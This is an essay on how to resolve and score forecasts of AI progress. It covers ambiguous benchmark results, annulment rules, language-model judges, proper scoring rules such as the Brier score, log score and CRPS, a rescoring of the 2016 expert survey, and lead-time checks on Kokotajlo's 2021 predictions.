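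Doubts about a measure sometimes arise after the deadline. The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked forecasters to predict the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by the end of the year. The median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. When Epoch AI reviewed the results, it doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved all the other problems would score 84%.

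The 88% forecast still failed, because the question was about the best score on the benchmark, faults included. But the audit weakens the conclusion that forecasters expected too much of AI, and a verifier should note this next to the verdict.

The forecast itself can also contain a mistake. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that coding time horizons were on pace with the central trajectory of the project's forecasting model, but behind a curve that the project had graphed in error. A forecast's graphs count as part of its exact wording, so the verifier should grade the curve that readers saw and report the result for the intended curve second.

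### One system with several scores

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. A forecast that an AI system would reach 80% by the end of 2026 has come true if the second score counts; otherwise, it is still open.

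The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and a judge should use it for any forecast that compares models from different companies. If the forecast was about whether AI could solve these puzzles by any means, 99.9% is the better evidence. If the forecaster wrote only "80% on ARC-AGI-3", the judge has to decide which figure to use.

Smaller differences in the test setup can also decide a close forecast. METR ran OpenAI's o3 model on the same tasks with two versions of its test software and got a horizon of 94 minutes with the old version and 78 minutes with the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 hours 59 minutes on METR's full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks whose text is private. Higher scores on a few public tasks explain nearly all of that gap. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the gap mostly shows how much a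 handful of tasks can affect the result.

The number of attempts also matters. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, a survey by Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), excluded OpenAI's reported score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts. The survey accepted only single attempts on that benchmark, on the ground that a programmer fixing a real bug can't see the hidden tests that would identify the best attempt. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks, it accepted the best of 128 attempts if the whole run cost less than human labour. These rules are sensible, but the eventual table of results still lists 71.7% as the SWE-bench score after o3, so anyone who uses that figure as the baseline for a forecast of no change is using a score the organisers had rejected.

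The forecaster's starting figure and the final result may also come from different testers. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, and the survey showed forecasters 24%. Epoch's own best result for o3 was 18.7%, and the final result of 40.7% also came from Epoch's tests. The score rose about 17 points from the figure forecasters saw, but 22 points from Epoch's own earlier result.

When a forecast names its source vaguely, the judge has even more freedom. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs on "a major leaderboard". It counted this as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on one web-development leaderboard in July. The wording allows that, although a reader might well have expected an overall lead.

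### Late and partial evidence

The 2025 survey used questions fixed in advance, and several people worked on its results, but three of the outcomes show that the evidence needed to settle a question can be hard to obtain.

OSWorld measures how well AI systems carry out ordinary tasks on a computer. Epoch first reported a best score of 66.3% for the end of 2025, then corrected it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6. The corrected score was also higher than the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved. A forecast that AI would match those students by the end of 2025 would therefore have been judged false before the correction and true after it.

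Even the corrected comparison is unreliable. The students worked on the original 369 tasks, and an update in July 2025 changed most of them. The maintainers have since altered about a tenth of the instructions, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. A judge can say that the best published score exceeded 72.4%, but can't say with much confidence that the system would have beaten the students on the test they took.

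The survey's RE-Bench question asked for the best average score on the "original 7" tasks, where 1 is the score of a reference solution by a human expert. The survey used a score of 1.13 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which covered only five of those tasks. The model's average over all seven would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. The median forecast of 1.1 therefore looks good, but nobody can tell whether it was slightly high or slightly low. Epoch adds that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

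For a forecast of a quantity, accepting the five-task figure with a note seems fair, because the figure is probably close. It would be a poor basis for deciding a yes/no forecast with a threshold of 1.1. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked Metaculus users the same question. The title there also says "original 7", so a strict judge could reasonably annul the question.

The result on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, had the same defect on a smaller scale. Anthropic ran 39 of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, or 82%. Including the missing task would have made the score either 80% or 82.5%, so the judge could check that it didn't change the verdict on most forecasts. When evidence is incomplete, a judge should work out the result under the best and worst cases, and rule only if both give the same verdict.

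The third outcome concerned risk ratings that OpenAI assigned to its own models. Survey respondents forecast whether OpenAI would report a "High" rating for persuasion by the end of 2025. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and the organisers had little choice but to annul the question. Whenever a forecast relies on a company's own reports, the company can make the question unanswerable by ceasing to report.

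The organisers were less consistent on the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they wouldn't be able to resolve this question either, because the new framework tracked these risks differently. The final table nonetheless lists it as "yes". Epoch argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of High. That may be right, but the question was about what OpenAI would report, and OpenAI had stopped using the old scale. The median forecast was 30%, so resolving the question as "yes" gives it a squared error of 0.49. If the organisers had annulled the question, that forecast would not have been scored.

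The organisers handled a change to the revenue question better. The question covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which bought the social network X during the survey year. In May the organisers said they would estimate xAI's revenue from AI and leave out the rest. An estimate is weaker evidence than a published figure, but they announced the rule more than seven months before the deadline, when nobody knew whom it would favour.

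### When a person or a panel decides

Some forecasts can't be checked against an existing source. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which forecasters estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, was to affirm by certain years that AGI exists. Bostrom's answer would settle the question, so forecasters didn't have to agree on a definition of AGI. Rose Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median estimates were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median for all experts was 45.5% by 2050.

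These forecasts depend on Bostrom's judgement as well as on AI progress. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as deep. That was lower than their 2050 forecast on the Bostrom question, although AGI can't be less likely by the later date if the definition stays the same. Perhaps they expected Bostrom to accept something weaker. The groups also differed, since about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 78 answered the later survey, which didn't reward accuracy.

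Even with discussion, the spread of the AI experts' estimates on the Bostrom question roughly tripled during the tournament, though there were only about five experts. The question runs to 2100, so it also needs someone to replace Bostrom, who was born in 1973, as judge.

A panel depends less on one person's views. The Forecasting Research Institute uses panel votes in its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one question, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected in November 2025, it corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

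The difference can be large. Take two panelists who both answer 23%:

- Anna thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects every panelist to recognise it if it happens, and none to choose "rapid" otherwise.
- Ben thinks it has a 5% chance. He expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

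Anna and Ben give the same answer, although Anna thinks rapid progress is more than four times as likely as Ben does. The best answer also depends on the scoring. LEAP scores these questions by squared error, which rewards stating the expected share. If it used absolute error, Anna should answer 0%, because she thinks that is the most likely result and any higher answer would increase her average error. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one respondent admitted misreading the question.

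The Forecasting Research Institute had a good reason to ask about the vote, because in 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the votes. It also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. The remedy is to ask panelists for both their own probability of rapid progress and the vote they expect, and to score only the vote forecast. The institute's yes/no vote on AGI avoids part of the confusion because the answers are probabilities, though they are still probabilities of a vote.

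### Independent judges, published reasons and a rule for annulment

Several judges are more reliable than one only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each get 5% of questions wrong, independently, the majority will be wrong on about 0.7% of them, but if all three get the same questions wrong, the majority will still be wrong on 5%. So each judge should write down a verdict before seeing the others', and at least one should have no connection with the forecaster, as in the independent gradings of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions.

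Planned Obsolescence uses a looser method for some of its 2026 forecasts, such as whether AI can organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. If a test is too expensive to run, friends who know current AI well will decide. These friends may be excellent judges, but readers would have more reason to trust the verdicts if the blog named them and published each friend's answer.

Publishing the reason for each verdict lets readers disagree with one verdict without rejecting the whole record. The State of AI Report puts a short explanation beside each verdict. It marked its prediction about an acclaimed AI-made film "partial" because a short film won a festival's public vote but then met a backlash, and broad acclaim remained unproven. A Brier score needs each outcome to be a 1 or a 0, so a reader who wants to compute one can use the explanation to decide which number to assign to a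 "partial" verdict.

The record should include the rule for annulment from the start. For the persuasion question, the rule could have been "If OpenAI drops this category, the last rating it gave decides." The last rating was below High, so the question would have resolved "no", and a forecaster who had said 40% would have received a squared gap of 0.16. A rule to annul the question would have been just as fair, but choosing between the two rules after April 2025 would have been unfair because everyone knew by then which forecasters each rule helped. The record should also list every annulled question, so that readers can check whether the annulled questions are the ones the forecaster would probably have gotten wrong.

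### Language models as judges

Careful judging is slow, and some language models can now search the web and apply a written test. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how well they do this. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about politics, markets, court cases and other news in the autumn of 2025, and other agents resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro judged each question, one with different instructions. If they disagreed, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion.

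An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been annulled. From this sample, the team estimated an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The agents were worst at recognising that a question had no valid answer. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, all because the required data were unavailable, and the agents had caught only one of them. Over the full set, all five annulments came from the Claude agent. The Gemini agents would have annulled none, and they tended to accept snippets of search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. The team estimated that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, which would be nearly 60. Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate at Metaculus at about 8%.

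These results probably overstate how well the method would judge AI forecasts. The team started with 14,073 questions and kept only those that other agents rated unambiguous and very certainly resolvable by an agent. A forecast about OSWorld or persuasion ratings might not have passed that filter. The agents' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 or more, which suggests that identical copies share some mistakes.

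Even a small rate of judging errors can distort a good forecaster's score, and the errors do the most damage to forecasters who were confident and right. Someone who gives a 95% chance to each of 100 events, all of which happen, should have a Brier score of 0.0025. If the judge wrongly rules that two of them didn't happen, the score becomes 0.0205, about eight times as bad. The same two errors would only move a forecaster who said 60% each time from 0.16 to 0.164.

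The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours. The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions. A person could check those and a random sample of 100 others in about 50 hours, which would catch many of the errors and give a new estimate of how many remain.

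## Scoring probabilities, dates and quantities

The Brier score works well for ordinary yes/no questions, but it gives nearly the same score to forecasts of 99% and 99.9%, and it can't score a date or a quantity directly. Readers also can't tell from a score such as 0.21 alone whether the forecaster did well.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 70% scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and lower is better, as with the Brier score. Some scorers drop the minus sign, so that higher is better.

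| Stated probability | Squared gap if it happens | Squared gap if it fails | Log score if it happens | Log score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The logarithmic score penalizes a miss at 99% twice as much as a miss at 90%, while the Brier score penalizes it only about a fifth more. Suppose that 97 of 100 events happen, and that one forecaster said 97% each time and another said 99.9%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.0291 and 0.0299, but their logarithmic scores are 0.135 and 0.208. Only the logarithmic score makes it obvious that the second forecaster was overconfident, expecting one miss in a thousand and getting three in a hundred.

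Under the logarithmic score, a single miss at 100% gives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. A scorer can cap probabilities at, say, 1% and 99%, but should announce the cap in advance. The logarithmic score also magnifies judging errors. If a judge wrongly rules that an event forecast at 99% did not happen, the forecaster takes a penalty of 4.61, more than six times the penalty for a 50% forecast. Where verdicts are doubtful, as they often are in AI, the Brier score is the safer main score.

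### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If someone believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when q equals p. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is also lowest at q = p.

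Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If a contest used the plain gap between probability and outcome as the penalty, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Forecasters would report certainty they didn't have, and nobody could recover their real beliefs from their answers.

### Dates and quantities

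For a forecast spread over many possible dates or values, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It treats the forecast as a long row of yes/no questions ("by the end of 2026?", "by the end of 2027?") and adds up the squared gaps. In symbols,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx,

where F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome is x or lower, and H(x) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there on.

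Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2026, 30% in 2027, 30% in 2028 and 20% in 2029, and it arrives in 2027.

| By the end of | Stated chance that it has happened | Had it happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | No (0) | 0.04 |
| 2027 | 50% | Yes (1) | 0.25 |
| 2028 | 80% | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| 2029 | 100% | Yes (1) | 0 |

The score is 0.33 years. A forecast of just "2028" would score 1, because the CRPS of a single date or value is its distance from the outcome. A forecast that spread the probability evenly over the ten years from 2026 to 2035 would score 2.05, so a vague forecast can score worse than a precise one that narrowly misses.

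The logarithmic score can also be used for dates, but it ignores how far the rest of the forecast was from the actual date. If an event happens in 2027, and two people each gave that year a 30% chance but put the remaining 70% on 2028 and 2060 respectively, their logarithmic scores are identical. Their CRPS values are 0.49 years and about 16 years.

A verifier can also score part of a date forecast before the event happens, by answering one of the yes/no questions at the end of each year. For a forecast with a median of 2050, the early answers cover only a small part of the distribution.

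### Skill scores

The skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The formula works for any score where 0 is perfect and lower is better.

A skill score can depend more on the baseline than on the forecaster. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which missed the actual 80.9% by 7.1 points. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the starting score as 55.0%, or 71.7% after OpenAI's o3 appeared. A forecast of no change from 55.0% would have missed by 25.9 points, which gives the forecasters a skill of 0.73. A forecast of no change from 71.7% would have missed by only 9.2 points, which lowers their skill to 0.23. The organisers had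 rejected the 71.7% score, so 0.73 is the fairer figure, but anyone quoting either should name the starting score.

### Scoring a forecast that changes

People revise their forecasts, so a verifier has to decide which version to score. Suppose a forecaster on a year-long question says 40% for the first 200 days, 70% for the next 100 and 95% for the last 65, and the event happens on the last day.

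| What the verifier scores | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The opening forecast | 0.36 |
| The average over all 365 days | 0.22 |
| The closing forecast | 0.0025 |

The same record looks worse than a coin flip by its opening score, slightly better than one by its daily average, and nearly perfect by its closing score. The opening score measures foresight, while the closing score mostly measures whether the forecaster was following the news, and someone who joined in the last week at 95% would match it. The daily average rewards early and frequent updating, but it needs a rule for questions that end early. If the event had happened on day 50, the forecaster's average would be 0.36 over the days the question was open, or 0.05 if the remaining 315 days counted as zeros. A fair record uses scoring dates fixed in advance and reports the opening score separately.

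### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

One well-documented attempt to score AI experts' forecasts uses a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran with academic colleagues in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers answered, 21% of those invited. All had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, but each person saw only four, so each milestone got 24 to 52 answers.

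Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the first group's median answers about six and a half years later. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. He called his post quick work and warned that some verdicts were subjective, but he published every median and verdict, so anyone can recalculate the score.

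| Probability as scored | Milestones | Reached | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, or 0.2125 when divided by 32. More than 70% of the total comes from six milestones that AI reached even though they counted as 10% forecasts, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python code.

Whether 0.2125 shows skill depends on the baseline. Picking 10%, 50% or 90% at random would have scored about 0.36, which gives the experts a skill of 0.40. Their skill falls to 0.15 against a constant forecast of 50%, and to 0.01 against a constant forecast of 31%, the share of milestones reached. The last comparison is harsh because nobody knew that share in 2016, but it means the experts barely distinguished the milestones AI would reach from those it wouldn't. On the logarithmic score, they did slightly worse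 than the constant 31% forecast, 0.65 against 0.62.

Levermore found some evidence that the forecasters knew which areas would advance first. When he shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, but he did this only once, and another shuffle could have given a noticeably different figure.

### How much the verdicts matter

Readers contested several verdicts in two online discussions, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum and *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* on LessWrong. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed two of them, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft II players and that it could explain its moves in games to a layman. The second change raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The first had no effect on the score because the StarCraft forecast counted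 as 50%, which scores 0.25 whichever way the judge rules.

The readers also argued about whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades. Levermore had marked this false, and a history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay 5 out of 9. Levermore later thought that GPT-4 met the test, but he left it out because of his February 2023 cut-off. Counting GPT-4 would have raised the score to 0.24.

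His interval of 7 to 15 milestones therefore produces a wide range of Brier scores. The score would be 0.34 if AI had really reached five more of the milestones scored at 10%, and 0.14 if it had reached three fewer of them. Anyone who quotes 0.21 should include that range.

### Moving every date earlier or later

Levermore also tested whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall by stretching or shrinking all their dates and scoring them again. The original dates scored best, which he concluded was a small reason to trust the survey's other forecasts.

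That conclusion is sensitive to rounding. He scored each milestone at 5.5 years after the survey but used only the three probabilities in the questionnaire, rounding down to the nearest one. If the median respondent gave 10% at three years and 50% at six, he scored 10%, although the implied chance at 5.5 years was above 40%. The right-hand column below instead draws straight lines between the points, starting from zero in 2016 and staying at 90% after the last point.

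| Dates | Published score | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |

(His summary gives 0.26 for the first row.) With straight lines, the actual dates still score best, but only in the third decimal place, and one changed verdict could reverse the order. The data show that the experts weren't wildly too early or too late in the first six years, but not that their dates were right to within 20%.

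Levermore thought that rounding down penalised the experts unfairly. It did make them look more cautious than they were, since the rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 expected milestones, against about 9 with straight-line interpolation. But rounding barely changes the Brier score, because it also reduced the penalty for their worst miss. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would beat the best human players at new levels of the game Angry Birds within four years, and a 90% chance within six. Interpolation gives 80% at 5.5 years, which rounding cut to 50%. AI had not reached the milestone by then, so rounding reduced the squared error from 0.64 to 0.25.

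Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling" and cites Angry Birds as the only milestone not reached by the date the experts had given a 90% chance. But only three of those dates had passed by February 2023, so the experts had missed one in three.

Straight lines are also crude. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. A verifier should try at least two methods and check whether the conclusion holds.

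### Reading "feasible" as "publicly done"

Nobody can observe what a lab could do if it chose to, so Levermore counted a milestone as reached only if someone had publicly done it. Levermore also allowed labs an extra year, so a forecast for 5.5 years after the survey needed a public result within 6.5 years. Without the extra year, the Angry Birds forecast would have counted as 90% and the Brier score would have been 0.23.

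His reading is practical, but it counts forecasts as wrong when nobody tried the task. He suspected that this had happened with the Angry Birds forecast. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, he considered four neglected milestones: Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and winning at Go after no more practice games than a human champion has played. After less than 15 minutes' thought, he guessed a 40% to 50% chance that the top labs would have managed two of them if they had tried a year earlier.

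Most of this doubt doesn't affect the published score, because three of the four milestones counted as 50% forecasts, which score the same however the judge rules. With straight lines, ruling those three feasible would improve the score from 0.22 to 0.20. The ruling on Go matters more. Ruling it feasible would worsen the score, because the experts thought that milestone unlikely so soon.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

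AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked half its respondents how many years it would take for an event to reach a given probability, and the other half how likely the event was within a given number of years. The two groups' answers often disagreed, even though "50% likely in ten years" means the same whichever number the respondent supplies. For an AI-written song good enough for the US Top 40, the first group gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance, while the second group gave a 27.5% chance within ten years.

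AI Impacts describes the effect as consistent: asking for probabilities produces later forecasts. For the narrow milestones this overstates it. Fifteen of them had a median of exactly ten years for an even chance. When the other half of the sample gave probabilities for ten years, the median was below 50% for seven of these, exactly 50% for five and above it for three. The average was 42%. (Levermore also doubted that the effect was consistent, but in his sample of ten he put speech transcription on the wrong side.)

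Across all 32 milestones, the probability answers imply that about 13 would be feasible by mid-2026, while the year answers, interpolated linearly, imply about 18. A verifier who found that AI had reached 15 could call the same experts too cautious based on their probability answers or too optimistic based on their year answers.

Levermore scored only the year answers, because none of the other half's dates had arrived. That was reasonable in 2023, but the score of 0.21 covers only one wording of the questions. Asterisk's praise for the essay forecast has the same weakness. It credits the experts with expecting AI essays in 2023, and the year answers do give an even chance by then. But the probability answers gave only 25% by 2026, and Grace and colleagues' combined estimate was 9.6 years, or early 2026.

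The wording mattered even more for high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving within 40 years. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, and followed questions about particular jobs, the median was 90 years. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

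Both effects appeared again in later rounds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The forecast was an even chance of machines mastering all tasks in 17 years among researchers who gave dates, and in 34 years among those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the December 2024 round, the forecast date was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

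Wording may not explain the whole gap between tasks and occupations. In 2023, the questions about all tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, but the questions about occupations didn't. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to. Whatever the cause of the gap, "researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" is an incomplete entry in a forecast record.

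### The ten-year answers fall due

The ten-year forecasts came due in June 2026. Levermore wrote in 2023 that he would probably update his post in a year, but no full rescoring seems to have appeared. One would need 32 new verdicts, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 is enough to reach three of them, one provisionally.

The milestone for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, was to match the best human entrants. In the answers given as years, AI had a 10% chance of reaching it within 15 years and a 50% chance within 35, or by 2051. In the answers given as probabilities, it had a 5% chance within ten years. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's AI predictions, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. A year earlier, the best systems had won gold but failed the hardest problem. *Faster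 AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes the conclusion of Stanford's 2026 AI Index that frontier models "meet or exceed human capabilities" in competition mathematics.

The Olympiad results are indirect evidence because the contest is for school pupils, tests a narrower range of mathematics than the Putnam, and took place about two weeks after the ten-year mark. But the survey question was only whether a leading lab could do it within a year, which is very likely given that systems have achieved perfect Olympiad scores. The forecast therefore probably came true, and a marked set of Putnam answers would settle it.

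The history essay milestone is easier to score. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached it within months of the survey's 2022 round, and Levermore had already judged that GPT-4 met it. The paper also says that AI has reached the milestone of answering easily searchable questions better than an expert, which Levermore had already marked true.

| Milestone | Chance by 2026, probability answers | Chance by 2026, year answers | Verdict | Squared gaps |
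|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | 7% | Probably came true | 0.90 and 0.87 |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 25% | 65% | Came true | 0.56 and 0.12 |
| Answer searchable factual questions | 50% | 90% | Came true | 0.25 and 0.01 |

The Putnam forecast would be badly wrong under either wording, and the 5% answer would get a logarithmic score of about 3. For the essay, the people who gave years look like fairly good forecasters and those who gave probabilities look like poor ones, though both groups came from the same population.

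Three milestones are too few to represent all 32, especially since all three concern language or mathematics, where AI has done well. Levermore had found progress slower than expected in robotics and games. Other evidence suggests that the good result of 2023 may not last. The forum reader who prompted his two changes pointed out that ChatGPT reached some milestones within months that respondents in 2022 had still placed about five years away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' forecasts for the previous 18 months were too slow. Both comparisons involve different groups of experts from the one in 2016, so neither can replace the missing verdicts.

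## Comparing claimed lead times with measured ones

A verifier can check the forecast "This will happen in twelve months" by seeing whether the event has happened when the twelve months are up. Someone who says "I saw this coming twelve months ahead" after the event is describing their own past statements, so the verifier has to find those statements and date them.

Checking a prediction takes three dates: the day the forecaster published it, the day they expected the event, and the day the event happened. They give four numbers:

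- claimed lead time = expected date − publication date
- measured lead time = actual date − publication date
- signed error = measured lead time − claimed lead time
- ratio = measured lead time ÷ claimed lead time

Suppose a forecaster writes on 1 March 2024 that a company will release a product in 12 months, and the company releases it on 1 September 2025. The claimed lead time is 12 months and the measured one is 18, so the error is +6 months and the ratio is 1.5. A negative error would mean the event came sooner than predicted.

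The error matters most to people who planned around the date. The ratio of measured to claimed lead time lets readers compare short and long forecasts. If an event happens six months late, the ratio is 1.05 for a ten-year forecast, which would be very accurate, and 3 for a three-month forecast.

Many forecasts give a window, such as "in 2025" or Amodei's "three to six months" for AI-written code. The verifier can measure the error from the middle of the window or from its nearest edge. Measuring from the nearest edge is more lenient, especially toward forecasters who choose wide windows, so the record should state which point the verifier used.

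### Claims of foresight

The lead time of a prediction is measured from the first dated statement specific enough to have been wrong. Suppose an investor says in April 2026 that she foresaw the January 2026 chip shortage three years ahead. In January 2023 she had posted, "Hardware will matter more than people think." In June 2024 she wrote that demand for AI chips would exceed supply before the end of 2026. No outcome could have proved the 2023 post wrong, so her lead time is measured from June 2024. It is 19 months, compared with the 36 she claimed, a ratio of 0.53.

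The verifier should also check whether the forecaster changed her mind between the forecast and the outcome. If she wrote in March 2025 that supply would keep up, and returned to her old view that October, her lead time is only the three months from October to the outcome.

The record of a forecast should include both how early the forecaster named the event and how far off the predicted date was, because a forecast can have a long measured lead time and still be inaccurate. If someone predicted in 2021 that an event would occur in 2040, and it occurred in 2022, they named it a year before it happened, but anyone who relied on their date would have been unprepared.

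### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. He wrote it one year at a time, treating each year as settled before writing the next, and expected reality to diverge from it quickly. He later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the older post as his credentials: "He got it all right."

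The next sentence listed three exceptions: American limits on chip exports to China; the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray alliances; and AI-generated propaganda, which had not risen as he expected. The chip and Diplomacy predictions have dates to compare.

| Event | Predicted date | Actual date | Claimed lead time | Measured lead time | Signed error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
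| US limits on chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | October 2022 | 35 months | 14 months | −21 months | 0.40 |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 (middle of the year) | November 2022 | 47 months | 15 months | −32 months | 0.32 |

Both events came in less than half the time he had allowed. They also show how easily people can overstate a forecast's lead time. Kokotajlo named the chip controls 14 months ahead, but an admirer might say he saw them coming three years ahead because he wrote about 2024 in 2021.

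The date in the chip row comes from Astral Codex Ten. Under the heading 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that the two countries were "in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs", and gave no month. If he meant that the battle would begin that year, the claimed lead time is between 29 months, which gives a ratio of 0.48, and 40 months, which gives 0.35. If he was describing the situation in 2024, the prediction came true, but there is no starting date to compare. The prediction was also safer than it looks, because the United States had put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019.

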